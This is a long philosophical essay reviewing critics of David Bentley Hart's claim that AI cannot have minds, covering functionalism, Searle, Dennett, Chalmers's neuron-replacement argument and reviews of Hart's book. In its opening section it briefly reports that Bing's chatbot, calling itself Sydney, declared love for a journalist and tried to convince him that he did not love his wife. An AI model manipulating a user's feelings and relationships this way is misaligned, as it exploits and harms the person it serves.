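# Critical responses to David Bentley Hart's denial that AI can have a mind

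## Hart's argument that computers cannot have minds

David Bentley Hart (born 1965) is an American philosopher and Eastern Orthodox theologian who holds that no computer will ever think, understand anything or be conscious. He thinks the idea of a thinking machine is a category error, like asking what the number seven weighs, so faster chips and better programs would make no difference. Many philosophers of mind in the English-speaking world disagree. They think that having a mind depends on what a system does, and that something other than a brain could in principle do it.

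Hart has argued for years that computers cannot have minds. He wrote a 2017 essay on Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher best known for explaining consciousness in wholly physical terms. His 2022 essay on the philosopher David Chalmers, *Reality Minus* in The New Atlantis, is about minds in simulated worlds. Hart (2023) turned to chatbots in *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all*, a short essay for the online magazine Psyche that sets out the case against conscious computers. *The Pool of Narcissus*, in Das Goetheanum, is a longer version with extra material on linguistics. Hart (2024) defended the claim about machines as part of a much bigger claim, that mind is the foundation of everything, in *All Things Are Full of Gods*, a very long book that Yale University Press published on 27 August 2024.

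### The terms of the dispute

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A thought about Paris has this property, unlike a pebble. The term covers beliefs, fears and memories as well as intentions.

Syntax is the set of rules for arranging symbols, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, use the example of addition, where the rules apply to decimal numerals and the numerals name numbers. A child who has learned to carry the one can get sums right just by following the syntactic rules, without using the semantic fact that "12" stands for twelve.

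*Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo 2026) defines the theory as the claim that the mind is a computing system. Part of its support comes from the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and using language. Functionalism is the broader doctrine that the role a mental state plays in a system determines what kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). On this view pain is, roughly, the state that bodily damage causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away. If a state of a silicon system played that role, it would be pain too. A person can accept functionalism without thinking that the roles are computational, but Hart mostly uses "functionalism" for the two views together.

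Physicalism is the view that everything real, minds included, is physical or wholly dependent on the physical. Several of Hart's reviewers call it materialism.

### The argument of the Psyche essay

Hart was responding to an article by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who in February 2023 published the transcript of his long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot ran on a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further on human or automatic feedback. By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had said its name was Sydney, declared love for Roose and tried to convince him that he did not love his wife. Roose wrote that he could not shake the feeling that AI "had crossed a threshold". Hart thinks that if AI had crossed one, it was only in how flexible the algorithm had become.

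Hart compares us with Narcissus, the hunter in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection because he took it for someone else. In the book, he calls it the "narcissistic fallacy" when people see their own thinking reflected in a computer and suppose that somebody is there. The theologian Dieter de Bruin later applied this idea to AI-written songs and poems in *Roland reflects on the implications of generative artificial intelligence on homo-digitalis* (2025), crediting the creative agency to the programmers. Hart thinks people make the mistake worse when, having read a mind into the computer, they decide that their own minds must be computers.

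Hart does not number his steps, and the essay goes over the same ground more than once. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Meaning exists only for a mind. A road sign or a line of code is about something because somebody takes it that way. Without anyone who can read it, the sign is painted metal.

2. A computer holds physical marks, and they count as symbols only for the people who write and read them. Hart says this even of computation. When someone keys 7 + 5 into a pocket calculator and it shows 12, what happens inside is a series of voltages, and then some segments light up. That this is a sum, and a correct one, is true for the person holding the calculator. In the machine, Hart says, the representations "have no significance at all".

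3. Functionalism, as Hart describes it, builds the mind from the bottom up. Physical switches produce syntax, syntax produces meaning, and meaning produces consciousness and intention, or at least the illusion of them. The vocabulary is Dennett's: the brain is a "syntactic engine" that evolution has enabled to work as a "semantic engine".

4. This order is backwards. Syntax already presupposes meaning, because rules for arranging symbols need symbols to arrange, and meaning presupposes a mind.

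5. So a mind cannot come from meaning, syntax or physical marks. Those are things that minds produce, and in Hart's words "mind cannot arise from its own contingent consequences".

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, which Hart supports with evidence from linguistics in the Das Goetheanum version. He says that every known human language has a complete grammar and a complete system of meanings, and that nobody has managed to reconstruct a working half-language that came before. His main example is Merge, which the linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-author Robert Berwick propose as the most basic operation in grammar. Merge joins two items into a unit ("red" and "rose" make "red rose") and can then join that unit to something else. Hart argues that Merge is simple only inside a language that already has nouns, verbs, modifiers and the rest. Without them it has nothing to join, so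 it can't be the simple mechanism that a brain had before language, as it appears to be. He adds that computer code is also a kind of language, so functionalists face the same problem.

Hart has a similar complaint about memes, the small units of culture that Dennett thinks may have helped turn the syntactic engine into a semantic one. Since a meme already means something, Hart thinks Dennett is explaining intentionality with little pieces of intentionality, which "apparently magically pre-existed" it.

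The fifth step is also Hart's answer to attempts to explain thought by breaking it into parts. A functionalist hopes to find a thought's causes by breaking it into signs, the signs into syntax and the syntax into electrical events. Hart thinks this leads away from the causes, like analysing the ink of a letter to find its author.

### Books, abacuses and John Searle

Hart's favourite comparison is with a book. He says that anyone who thinks the syntax of a program exists inside the computer is mistaking "the ink, paper and glue in a bound volume" for the contents of the text. The obvious objection is that a computer, unlike a book, does things. Hart grants that the intentions of programmers and users guide a running computer, and that one mind can use it to turn meanings into marks, which another mind turns back into meanings. But he says the same is true of a book when somebody is reading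 it. In the longer version, he also discusses Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer. In principle, the engine could perform any function of a modern computer, though it might take untold centuries, so Hart thinks electronics add speed but nothing that looks more like thought.

In the Psyche essay, Hart says that describing the mind as a digital computer is no more sensible than describing it as an abacus or a library. He develops the abacus example further in the book. Charles Carman's review in The New Atlantis, *One to Zero*, explains that nobody supposes the beads know what it means for a bead to be on the left or the right. Only the person using the abacus knows that. Hart thinks that a language model, likewise, doesn't know what the words it moves around mean.

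Much of this resembles the work of the American philosopher John Searle. Hart credits him once, in the Das Goetheanum version, where he borrows Searle's phrase "derived intentionality" for the aboutness that a thing has only because minds give it meaning. Maps, signs, books and diagrams have it, and Hart thinks everything a computer produces does too. A thought, by contrast, is about something without needing a reader. Hart also says that this intrinsic intentionality is impossible without consciousness, though he leaves the argument to another time.

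Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room of 1980, describes a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle concluded that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind, because programs are purely syntactic and minds have contents of their own. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Chinese Room had shown that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", and his new point was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He meant that almost anything can count as a digital computer if somebody chooses to describe it that way. This is very close to Hart's claim that the machine contains no computations until a person reads them there, although the Psyche essay doesn't mention Searle.

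### The argument from unity

Hart has another argument, which doesn't depend on what symbols are. When someone looks round a room, hears a question and wonders whether to answer it, they experience all of this at once, from a single point of view. Hart says a computer has no "unified, simultaneous or subjective view of anything". Each of its operations passes its result to the next, but the operations stay separate, and nothing in the machine is aware of them all together.

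Hart thinks computers work so well precisely because they can process data without having to combine it into a single picture or judge whether the answer is right. The answer only has to be consistent with the program. In the longer version, he says that computers do not play chess, and that this is precisely why we can't beat them.

In *Escaping the Mind Machine* (RealClearBooks, 2024), a review of Hart's book, Sam Buntz compares Hart's argument with a passage that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in 1714. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill. A visitor walking around inside would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple and not to a machine. Hart similarly argues, in a passage that De Bruin quotes, that the mind "is not a machine; it is an act", and that one can understand an act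 only as a whole.

### Why Hart fears AI anyway

Hart is still wary of the technology. He points out that books have no minds either, yet they changed the world enormously after the invention of movable type. In the Das Goetheanum version, he sees no obvious limit to how effective derived intentionality could become, or how much it could look like independent action. He thinks an AI system could operate so cleverly that it might as well be a thinking agent with vast powers.

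Hart concludes that people who want to fear AI should fear it because it can never be conscious. Without consciousness it would have no conscience, so we would have nothing to appeal to if it "decided" (the quotation marks are Hart's) to harm us. He worries less about machines becoming like people than about people ending up as functions in a machine they no longer control. He doesn't predict this, but says it no longer seems entirely fanciful.

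### The book

*All Things Are Full of Gods* is a Platonic dialogue in which four Greek gods argue for six days. Psyche, the goddess of the soul, speaks for Hart on life and mind, her husband Eros on the ultimate ends of desire, and Hermes on language. Hephaistos, the blacksmith, defends physicalism against the other three. According to The New Atlantis, Hart says in the introduction that he sides with Psyche, Hermes and Eros, but that "Hephaistos is part of me" and speaks for his doubts.

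Hart's argument begins with a scene, also published separately in The Lamp as *The Irreducible*, in which Psyche has picked a rose after some hesitation, because she wanted it but was sorry to take it from the tree. From this small episode of wanting, weighing and deciding, she concludes that no machine ever has been or will be "conscious, capable of thought, or possessed of functions even remotely analogous" to those of a mind. She also concludes that the brain does not produce the mind, that the foundation of all reality is spiritual, and that everything exists through an infinite act of intelligence, which she calls God. Reviewers describe this position as monism, which in Hart's case means that all reality is ultimately one divine mind.

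Hephaistos doubts that so much follows from the example of a rose. He thinks that life is chemistry, and that mind is either something the brain's machinery does or the machinery itself. He answers the argument from unity by suggesting that the single, private self may be "a kind of holographic illusion" that many partial, unconscious representations generate together. Psyche replies that an illusion can only appear to a unified consciousness.

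He also suggests that a future science might close the gap. Psyche says it can't, because science describes things from the outside, in the third person, while consciousness is first-person "all the way down". More data about the brain would only add to the outside view. Hart uses the term "pleonastic fallacy" for the opposite belief, that enough small differences of quantity will eventually add up to a difference in kind. Seen & Unseen's *The provocateur philosopher who wants to wean us off the junk food* identifies this as the fallacy that comes up most often in the dialogue.

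The gods spend their first three days on rival pictures of nature, on mind and matter, and on the brain. They turn to machines on the fourth day, "Machine and Soul", which takes up about sixty of the book's roughly five hundred pages. That day they argue about functionalism, the computational theory of mind, and panpsychism, the view that all matter has some mental aspect. They say relatively little about language models, and most of that is an argument, which Carman later defended, about the randomness of literary text. The last two days are about nature and God, and a coda called "The Age of the Machine" follows.

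## Does Hart answer the functionalists? Holbo, Downes and the neuron-replacement argument

Hart had worked out much of this case years earlier, in reviews of books by philosophers he disagrees with. *The Illusionist* (The New Atlantis, 2017) is his review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in which Daniel Dennett tries to explain how minds could have evolved from things without minds. No reply to Hart by Dennett or Chalmers has turned up. The closest things to a functionalist response are two blog posts about the Dennett review and an argument Chalmers published in 1995, long before Hart attacked it.

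### Hart on Dennett

Dennett's account depends on "uncomprehending competences", small processes that each do a job without understanding the larger job they contribute to. Computers are full of them. An adding circuit, for example, works without understanding addition. Dennett thinks natural selection kept and combined such processes until some of the combinations amounted to comprehension. He compares conscious experience to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what the machine is doing.

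Hart thinks this story repeatedly assumes the mental abilities Dennett wants to explain. To avoid this, Dennett needs competences that don't depend on those abilities. In Hart's view, memes and words do depend on them. But a bacterium's ability to swim towards sugar clearly doesn't, and Dennett starts with competences of this sort. Hart would presumably reply that the bacterium isn't thinking, and that expecting enough steps of this kind to produce thought is the pleonastic fallacy, a charge he makes in this review.

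Hart says the comparison with an abacus would normally be enough, but he recognizes that Dennett would largely agree that computers only seem to be conscious agents. Dennett thinks the same is true of us. So Hart argues instead that only a conscious mind can have illusions, an argument he later gave to Psyche. He accuses Dennett of confusing whether we have experiences with whether they are accurate. This argument doesn't depend on symbols or syntax, and it is probably the best thing in the review.

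### Holbo on mockery

The philosopher John Holbo (2017), in *The Fallacy of Unnatural Deceleration?*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, wrote that he rather liked Hart's review, even though his own views are far closer to Dennett's. He objects that Hart moves too fast, writing with an air of effortless superiority and treating every mistake of Dennett's as obvious. Holbo thinks a writer going that fast can't admit that Dennett is wrong about something but not obviously wrong, because slowing down to argue the point would spoil the performance. Hart writes, "It is hard to know how to answer this argument without mockery," and Holbo doubts that Hart has ever tried. Because Hart invents two fallacies and accuses Dennett of them, Holbo invents one for Hart, named after an ancient argument that the heavenly bodies, being divine, can never slow down. He cheerfully admits that he has often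 committed it himself.

This is a point about style, and a mocking review can still be right. Holbo gets closer to the substance in the comments under his post, where he links to Dennett's paper "Real Patterns". He says that anyone who wants to know whether Dennett's views are serious has to engage with the serious work, not just make fun of the popular books. In the paper, Dennett argues that beliefs exist in the way patterns do. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than listing the data bit by bit, and talk of beliefs gives us a very short way to describe and predict what people do. This is quite different from calling beliefs an illusion, which is roughly how Hart presents Dennett's view. Hart could answer that a pattern is only a pattern for someone who sees it, whereas Dennett thinks it is there whether or not anyone does. The review doesn't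 address that disagreement.

A commenter who signs as Z made a more damaging complaint, because Z accepts Chomsky's linguistics but thinks Hart misused it. Hart says flatly that language cannot have grown out of simpler systems of words. Z thinks Hart was entitled to claim only that if Chomsky's theory of syntax is right, memes can't explain language. Another commenter, Rob Chametzky, defended Hart's tone on the grounds that almost everyone reading the review where Hart's piece appeared would already think Dennett was wrong, which may excuse the mockery but doesn't support the arguments.

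Phil Christman, who admires Hart, made a similar complaint in a 2022 profile for Commonweal, asking, "Must he bluster so?" He thought Hart too fond of saying that no serious scholar would deny something, and wished for more citations for Hart's wildly controversial claims. Christman was writing about Hart's theology and fiction, not about AI.

Hart's text gives Holbo's charge some support. In his 2022 review of Chalmers's book *Reality+*, also for The New Atlantis, Hart is more polite and calls Chalmers an accomplished and interesting thinker, but he also calls functionalism "in its every form and iteration, utter nonsense". As for the idea that our conscious states only appear to be conscious, he declines to discuss its absurdity and "will assume that it is self-evident". He had argued the point at length five years earlier, but someone who read only the review wouldn't know that.

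### Downes's point-by-point reply

A few weeks before Holbo's post, Stephen Downes (2017), a Canadian specialist in online learning, went through the same review almost line by line. He says he is using Hart's objections to set out his own view, not to defend Dennett. He holds that consciousness is sensation, "no more, no less".

Downes compares experience to fire. When wood burns, it turns into gases, char and soot, and the flame is the glowing soot. Someone who asks where the fire is, over and above all this, has misunderstood. Similarly, he says, signals from the senses pass through layers of neurons, activity deeper in the brain feeds back into the earlier layers, and experience is this process. The layers organise themselves, with no designer and no goal.

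The chemistry of burning explains why there is light and heat, but Hart complains that no amount of brain chemistry explains why anything feels like something. Downes replies that the feeling and the chemistry are the same thing. He imagines his eyes out of his head on stretched optic nerves, watching his own brain while someone prods him with a red-hot iron. Every time he felt pain he would see the neurons fire, so he concludes that the pain is the firing. But he would see the same thing if the firing caused the pain or merely accompanied it.

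Downes does better on the pleonastic fallacy. Hart's charge works only if the difference between conscious and unconscious things is absolute, and Downes asks why we should think so. Someone walking from India to China crosses the border at a particular step, but no single step takes a walker from the south of Asia to the north. Perhaps consciousness also changes gradually, with none in rocks, a little in plants, more in animals and a great deal in us. The challenge is fair because Hart mostly takes the absolute difference as given. But Downes's scale has a problem at the bottom, because going from no consciousness to a little looks very much like crossing a border.

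Hart and Downes also disagree about causal closure, the principle that physical events have only physical causes. Dennett uses it against Descartes, arguing that a soul that moved the body would break the laws of physics. Hart calls the principle a fantasy of total determinism, and adds that the objection treats the mind's influence as another exchange of energy. Downes answers that a materialist doesn't have to be a determinist. He is right, but his example, chaos theory, is deterministic, and quantum mechanics would have been a better one. He then argues that any non-physical cause strong enough to move a human body would violate many laws of physics, and that contemporary science has no room for one. That is a real argument against a soul that moves the body by exerting a force. It doesn't address Hart's suggestion that the mind acts in some other way, though Hart doesn't explain in the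 review what that way would be.

On intentionality, Downes mostly states a rival view rather than answering Hart's argument. He thinks a word's meaning is just its associations, as when a hunter sees a broken twig and thinks of his prey. Hart had already accepted that evolution could preserve a link between an animal's behaviour and its surroundings, but he denied that such a link is a sign, because a sign needs someone to interpret it.

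Downes has a stronger reply on grammar. In the question "Whose cake have you been eating?", the word "cake" belongs with "eating" despite the words between them. Hart thinks this kind of structure can exist only in language. Downes said in 2017 that a neural network could learn such links from a large body of examples, and that it would be surprising if there were any part of language that networks couldn't reproduce. Language models have since supported his view. But they learned from enormous numbers of sentences that people had already written, so their success is weak evidence about where the first sentences came from, which is what Hart was asking.

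Downes agrees with Hart that there is no intentionality in Searle's Chinese Room, but he says there is none in the brain either. Like Dennett, he argues that people are more like machines than we suppose, not that machines are more like people, so comparing computers with abacuses doesn't trouble him. He doesn't think consciousness is an illusion, though. He says he is immediately aware of his first-person point of view and doesn't infer it from anything else, which grants Hart much of what he wanted from Dennett. But Downes doesn't think illusions need a conscious mind, since a thermostat by an open window can wrongly register that the house is cold. His example shows that a thermostat can be wrong, but Hart was talking about how things seem to someone.

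### What Hart means by functionalism

Neither Downes nor Holbo asks whether Hart describes functionalism correctly. In *Reality Minus*, Hart calls it the dominant model of the mind in the English-speaking world. As he explains it, the brain runs a program that turns inputs into outputs, and the program includes states that seem to us to be conscious and meaningful but are neither.

Dennett might recognise much of Hart's account, but it adds to functionalism the claims that mental states are steps in a computation and that consciousness is an illusion. Chalmers, whose book Hart is reviewing, thinks consciousness is real, as Hart says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the computational version as one of several varieties, and describes functionalism as a whole as neutral between materialism and dualism, because a non-physical state could also play the right role. It also traces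 the doctrine back to Aristotle, who thought of the soul as the powers that enable a body to live, perceive and reason. Hart could usefully have mentioned this, since he criticises Dennett for ignoring Aristotle.

The difference matters because Hart's main argument is about symbols, and some versions of functionalism don't involve any. One example uses a method that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1972. Lewis starts with ordinary truths about pain. Injury tends to cause it, and it tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for it to stop, anxiety, and wincing. He then replaces each mental word with a letter, so pain becomes some state *x* that injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the states *y*, *z* and *w*, along with wincing. The letters appear only in the philosopher's definition. Nothing inside the creature has to be a symbol that somebody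 reads, so Hart's point that syntax presupposes meaning doesn't apply, though his arguments from unity and from first-person experience still do.

Hart treats the views as one because he thinks that anyone who says a mind could run on different "platforms" has decided, knowingly or not, that the mind is a program. But this doesn't follow. People make mousetraps out of wood, steel and plastic, and all of them are mousetraps because of what they do, but none of them runs a program. Neither Holbo nor Downes makes this objection, although it is the most direct reply to Hart's definition.

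Hart considers one way for Chalmers to avoid computational functionalism, which is to adopt integrated information theory. This theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, whatever it is made of. Hart calls the theory incoherent but leaves his reasons for another time. The charge that he neglects his opponents' views is therefore fair with regard to the definition.

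### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argued that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on those states. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, but it leaves out what the parts are made of.

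Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon copy of someone's brain, with exactly the same organisation, would feel nothing. A surgeon could make the copy gradually, replacing one neuron with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals just as the neuron did, then replacing its neighbour, and so on until only chips remain. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so the person's behaviour never changes. But the person starts with rich experience and, by assumption, ends with none, so the experience must disappear during the replacement.

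The experience might have vanished all at once. Then a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would make the difference between a whole field of experience and nothing, and Chalmers says no known law of nature has a jump like that. Or the experience might have faded gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process, watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow and that his head is throbbing, because he says whatever he would have said with his old brain. But he sees only a tepid pink and feels only the mildest twinge. Joe would then be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. He concludes that the experience wouldn't fade and that the silicon copy would be conscious.

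In Chalmers's second thought experiment, a surgeon installs a silicon backup for part of someone's brain, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make a red apple look blue to the person and then red again, without their noticing any change. Mogensen (2024) reports in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now thinks the story about Joe is stronger.

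Chalmers offers all this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He claims only that the laws of nature connect organisation with experience, and allows that an unconscious copy might still be logically possible. This helps explain why he can reason like a functionalist, which Hart finds odd because Chalmers is famous for his argument about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experience. That argument needs zombies to be logically possible, but not possible under the laws of our world.

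Hart answers that replacing neurons with chips would be "little more than a very slow process of suicide". He predicts "progressive derangement and stupefaction", ending in an inert mass of circuitry, rather than a patient who carries on talking happily about basketball. He asks why anyone should treat neurons as simple electrical conduits, when the brain also has enzymes and myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres), keeps growing and rerouting itself, and belongs to a body with a history. He compares Chalmers's confidence to sympathetic magic.

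This rejects the argument's set-up without challenging its reasoning. Chalmers stipulates that the chips preserve the organisation, and if the patient becomes deranged, they haven't. Searle had also suggested that the patient might slowly become paralysed, and Chalmers replied in a 1995 footnote that such a case is irrelevant because his principle covers only systems that keep the organisation. If silicon can't do a neuron's job, it is just the wrong example to use.

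Still, it is a big stipulation. Mogensen points out that the principle is conditional, so it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. In that case Hart would be right about computers even though Chalmers's principle was true. Hart doesn't establish this, because he asks good questions about what neurons do but gives no evidence that a chip couldn't do the parts that matter. His objection has more force against *Reality+*, where Chalmers proposes gradual replacement as a way for people to upload their minds, because that proposal depends on whether the replacement would actually work.

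Refuting the argument requires saying what happens to Joe's experience while his functions stay the same. Searle tried this by imagining a patient who is going blind and hears his own voice, out of his control, say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain works as before, so it has no room for his horrified new thoughts. Mogensen suggests that consciousness may be a pattern of specifically brain activity, and that it is vague how much silicon a brain can contain and still be a brain. Partway through the replacement, there would then be no fact about whether Joe has his original vivid experience or none, and he would never definitely have a faded one. Mogensen admits that many philosophers, including Chalmers, don't think consciousness can be vague in this way. Downes, in a short note, agrees with Chalmers about functional organisation, but not because of these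 arguments. He thinks they amount to saying that we couldn't tell by introspection if our neurons had turned into silicon.

Hart also accuses Chalmers of assuming what he sets out to prove, namely that the brain is basically a computer and the mind consists of its electrical impulses. The argument in the 1995 paper doesn't depend on either assumption. Its chips handle chemical signals too, and Chalmers says the principle would hold even if neurons did something that no computer could calculate. The charge of circularity is stronger against another step, where Chalmers says that Joe can't be malfunctioning because he functions just like the original person. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this begs the question, since Joe's introspection seems to be failing completely. Mogensen wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to repair this step.

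### Who gives a brain its meaning?

Hart's own argument is open to the same accusation. It starts from the claim that nothing physical means anything unless a mind interprets it. Everyone agrees that this is true of road signs, but many functionalists think that a brain state can be about something because of its causes and effects, without anyone interpreting it. If Hart simply assumes that this is impossible, he is assuming that they are wrong.

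Dennett (1988) denies the premise, arguing in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that the intentionality of human thought is derived too, just like a map's. One of his examples is the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If the owner ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state comes to mean that a Panamanian coin has arrived. The meaning changes because people have given the detector a new job, though nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks brain states also get their meaning from their jobs, which natural selection assigned. He also imagines a robot built to protect its owner's hibernating body for centuries. However clever the robot becomes, its goals derive from its owner's. Dennett thinks we are in effect survival machines of this kind for our genes, which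 understand nothing, so the meaning of our thoughts does not ultimately derive from a mind.

Hart would probably reply that "derived" has no meaning here, because a map gets its meaning from someone who has a meaning to give, and natural selection has none. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, also found Dennett's account unconvincing. In a footnote that Chametzky quoted under Holbo's post, Fodor joked that by Dennett's reasoning real bears are as artificial as teddy bears, because we stuff teddy bears and Mother Nature stuffs real ones. Fodor believed that intentionality has a natural explanation, but not a Darwinian one. So a philosopher can reject Hart's premise without accepting Dennett's account.

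Hart counters that functionalists tacitly assume intentionality by treating some physical events in the brain as symbols from the start. This objection is strong when applied to memes. Downes replies that people rarely plan a meme and usually just notice one spreading, but an unplanned joke still has to mean something to the people who repeat it.

The objection is weaker against simpler cases. In the 2017 review, Hart discusses Dennett's claim that bedbugs and mice acquired "semantic information" as they adapted to life alongside humans, without understanding any of it. Hart denies that this information is semantic, because "there is no such thing as mindless semantics", but he doesn't deny that selection can preserve useful links between behaviour and surroundings. So he and Dennett could agree about everything that happens in a bedbug and still disagree about whether to call it meaning.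 Hart defines semantic information as the interpretation of signs, which rules out Dennett's answer before the argument starts.

Hart begs the question against Dennett when he argues from signs, but not when he argues from experience, because most functionalists accept that we are conscious. But the argument from experience only establishes that consciousness is real, and a functionalist can agree and still think a machine could have it.

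## Is the book fair to physicalism? Brown, Brennan and Walden

Unlike Hart's essays, *All Things Are Full of Gods* is a dialogue, so he had to write the physicalist's lines as well as his own. Reviewers disagree about how fairly he did it. None of them writes as a physicalist, and most were reviewing for Christian magazines and journals.

### Three gods against one

The theologian David Brown (2025), in his *Book review* for the Church Times, thinks Hart biases the conversation against physicalism. The other gods call Hephaistos "Phaesty", which Brown finds patronising, and repeatedly dismiss his arguments in uncomplimentary terms, so that readers can reach only one conclusion. Brown also objects that Hephaistos, who is lame in Greek myth, offers his lameness as a symbol of how weak the physicalists' arguments are.

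The opening scene, which The Lamp published, partly supports Brown. It uses the nickname "Phaesty", and Psyche calls the idea of reducing first-person experience to third-person functions "utterly devoid of rational content", like reducing someone's height to their charisma. But she also compliments Hephaistos on summarizing her view succinctly. The joke about lameness differs from Brown's description, at least in this scene. Hephaistos says that losing the argument may only mean that he isn't a philosopher, and that physicalism could still be right. He then calls himself a "poor, lame, lumbering blacksmith", and Hermes tells him that false humility doesn't suit him.

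Daniel Walden is much happier with Hephaistos. In The Bulwark's *God Talk*, he calls the character "reasonable, intelligent, and well read" and finds Hart's case as a whole persuasive. He complains, however, that every god sounds like Hart. He quotes a long speech by Psyche and says its tone and cadence are Hart's "through and through". He preferred *Roland in Moonlight*, an earlier book in which Hart talks philosophy with his dog.

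Walden treats this as a literary fault, but it also bears on fairness. Carman, in The New Atlantis, sees no caricature in Hephaistos, because Hart says he uses the character to voice his own doubts. That helps explain why Hephaistos isn't a fool, but the doubts of someone who rejects physicalism may differ from the reasons of someone who believes it. An actual physicalist might have raised objections that never troubled Hart.

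Other reviewers are divided too. Ben Dearden, in Wayfare's *The Mysteries of Mind*, says the dialogue form forces Hart to defend physicalism fully rather than present a "straw man", although Hephaistos sometimes gives in too quickly, to keep the book moving. Alec Worrell-Welch admires the book, but says in *A Philosophy to Generate and Sustain Better Societies* that the gods lecture and interrupt one another, and that Hephaistos rarely gets more than passing remarks unless the others agree to let him lead. The reviewer for Seen & Unseen also regrets that the debate is three against one, and finds Hephaistos' opponents a little too pleased with themselves.

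The tone is often as Brown describes it, but Hephaistos has real objections and keeps his beliefs. Worrell-Welch quotes the end of the dialogue, where he says that they may not be able to agree but that they both love "the tormented, beautiful world".

Brown has a more serious criticism of Hart's conclusion. He agrees with Hart that nobody can translate the meaning of language into physical terms, or establish the material conditions for a particular thought, and he recommends the book as a present for anyone who thinks consciousness is easy to reduce to physics. But he says Hart moves too quickly from these points to monism, which he thinks is "equally insecure", and he finds Hart's account of God thinking through us "irritatingly vague". Brown advises Christians to live with some uncertainty. He thinks either physicalism or Hart's monism may turn out to be true, and doubts that Christian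 belief would have much trouble adapting to either.

Brown doesn't discuss machines, but his criticism affects what Hart says about them. Machines might have minds even if physicalism can't explain the mind. Chalmers, for instance, thinks physicalism is false but expects a silicon copy of a brain to be conscious. To rule this out, Hart needs his own account of what a mind is, which Brown finds the least secure part of Hart's argument.

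### Missing references

Robert Brennan (2026) makes more specific charges, with page numbers, in *David Bentley Hart*, a review for the ISCAST Journal, an Australian journal on Christianity and science. On pages 241 to 349, he says, Hart criticizes Dennett's ideas at length without making clear which works he means, and the book's few notes come pages after the discussion they belong to. Brown also points out that Hart usually names the philosophers and scientists but provides few endnotes and no bibliography.

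Those hundred or so pages can't all be about Dennett. On page 292, in a passage that Worrell-Welch quotes, Eros argues that no machine "ventures out from itself in desire", which applies to everyone's theory of thinking machines. But Brennan's complaint is fair. Dennett wrote about the mind for five decades and described consciousness in more than one way. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, he wrote that consciousness is the brain's "global accessibility", meaning roughly that information in one part is available to the others. This doesn't sound much like the view Hart's 2017 review attributes to him, that consciousness is an illusion. Perhaps Dennett thought the two descriptions were equivalent, but a reader needs a reference to find out which one Hart is attacking.

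Hart did this better in 2017, when he was reviewing a single book and gave a page number for Dennett's neglect of philosophers before Descartes. But he does name his living opponents this time, whereas a reviewer in Commonweal complained that his earlier book *That All Shall Be Saved* didn't name them and had no footnotes.

Brennan also accuses Hart of cherry-picking, with less success. He says Hart cites the physicist Paul Davies where they agree and leaves him out where Davies directly contradicts him (p. 357). This would be a serious fault, but Brennan doesn't say what the contradiction is or where Davies wrote it. His other example is that Hart uses a late chapter of *Insight*, by the Canadian philosopher Bernard Lonergan, without mentioning an important step of faith in an earlier chapter. But Brennan says Lonergan's reasons for this step would have helped Hart, so Hart is unlikely to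 have left it out to protect his argument.

Brennan is also wrong to complain that belief in one God enters the conversation abruptly on the fifth day, which he finds jarring among pagan gods. Psyche brings it up in the first scene, and Hephaistos sighs, "Ah, that again."

Brennan calls the book "hideously difficult to read" and thinks Hart could have made the same points in a fifth of the length. In her Christianity Today review, *David Bentley Hart's Brain-Breaking Argument for the Supremacy of the Mind* (2024), Nadya Williams thought she understood the overall argument but had trouble with many of the sentences. By the end she related best to Hephaistos because she was as lost as he was, though physicalism hadn't won her over.

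I found no reply by Hart to this book's reviewers. When critics attacked *That All Shall Be Saved*, Hart (2019) answered in *Good God?* that no hostile reviewer had engaged with the book he actually wrote. In a reply to Benjamin DeVan, however, he took some of the blame for being misread, saying he could have set out the argument in a more propositional form.

### The pleonastic fallacy

Brennan's remaining criticism matters most for AI. He says that the "pleonastic fallacy" is key to Hart's argument, but that Hart's definition isn't standard and his meaning remains unclear (pp. 41, 97, 308).

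The definition isn't standard, because the term is Hart's own, but its meaning is fairly clear. In his 2017 review for The New Atlantis, Hart defined the fallacy as trying to explain away "an absolute qualitative difference" by imagining a huge number of tiny quantitative steps across it. His main example is the difference between physical events and conscious experience. In the book's similar definition, which De Bruin quotes, the mistake is to think that enough finite steps could cross an infinite distance in quality, or even shorten it. Making a sound louder, for example, will never turn it into a colour or bring it any closer to being one.

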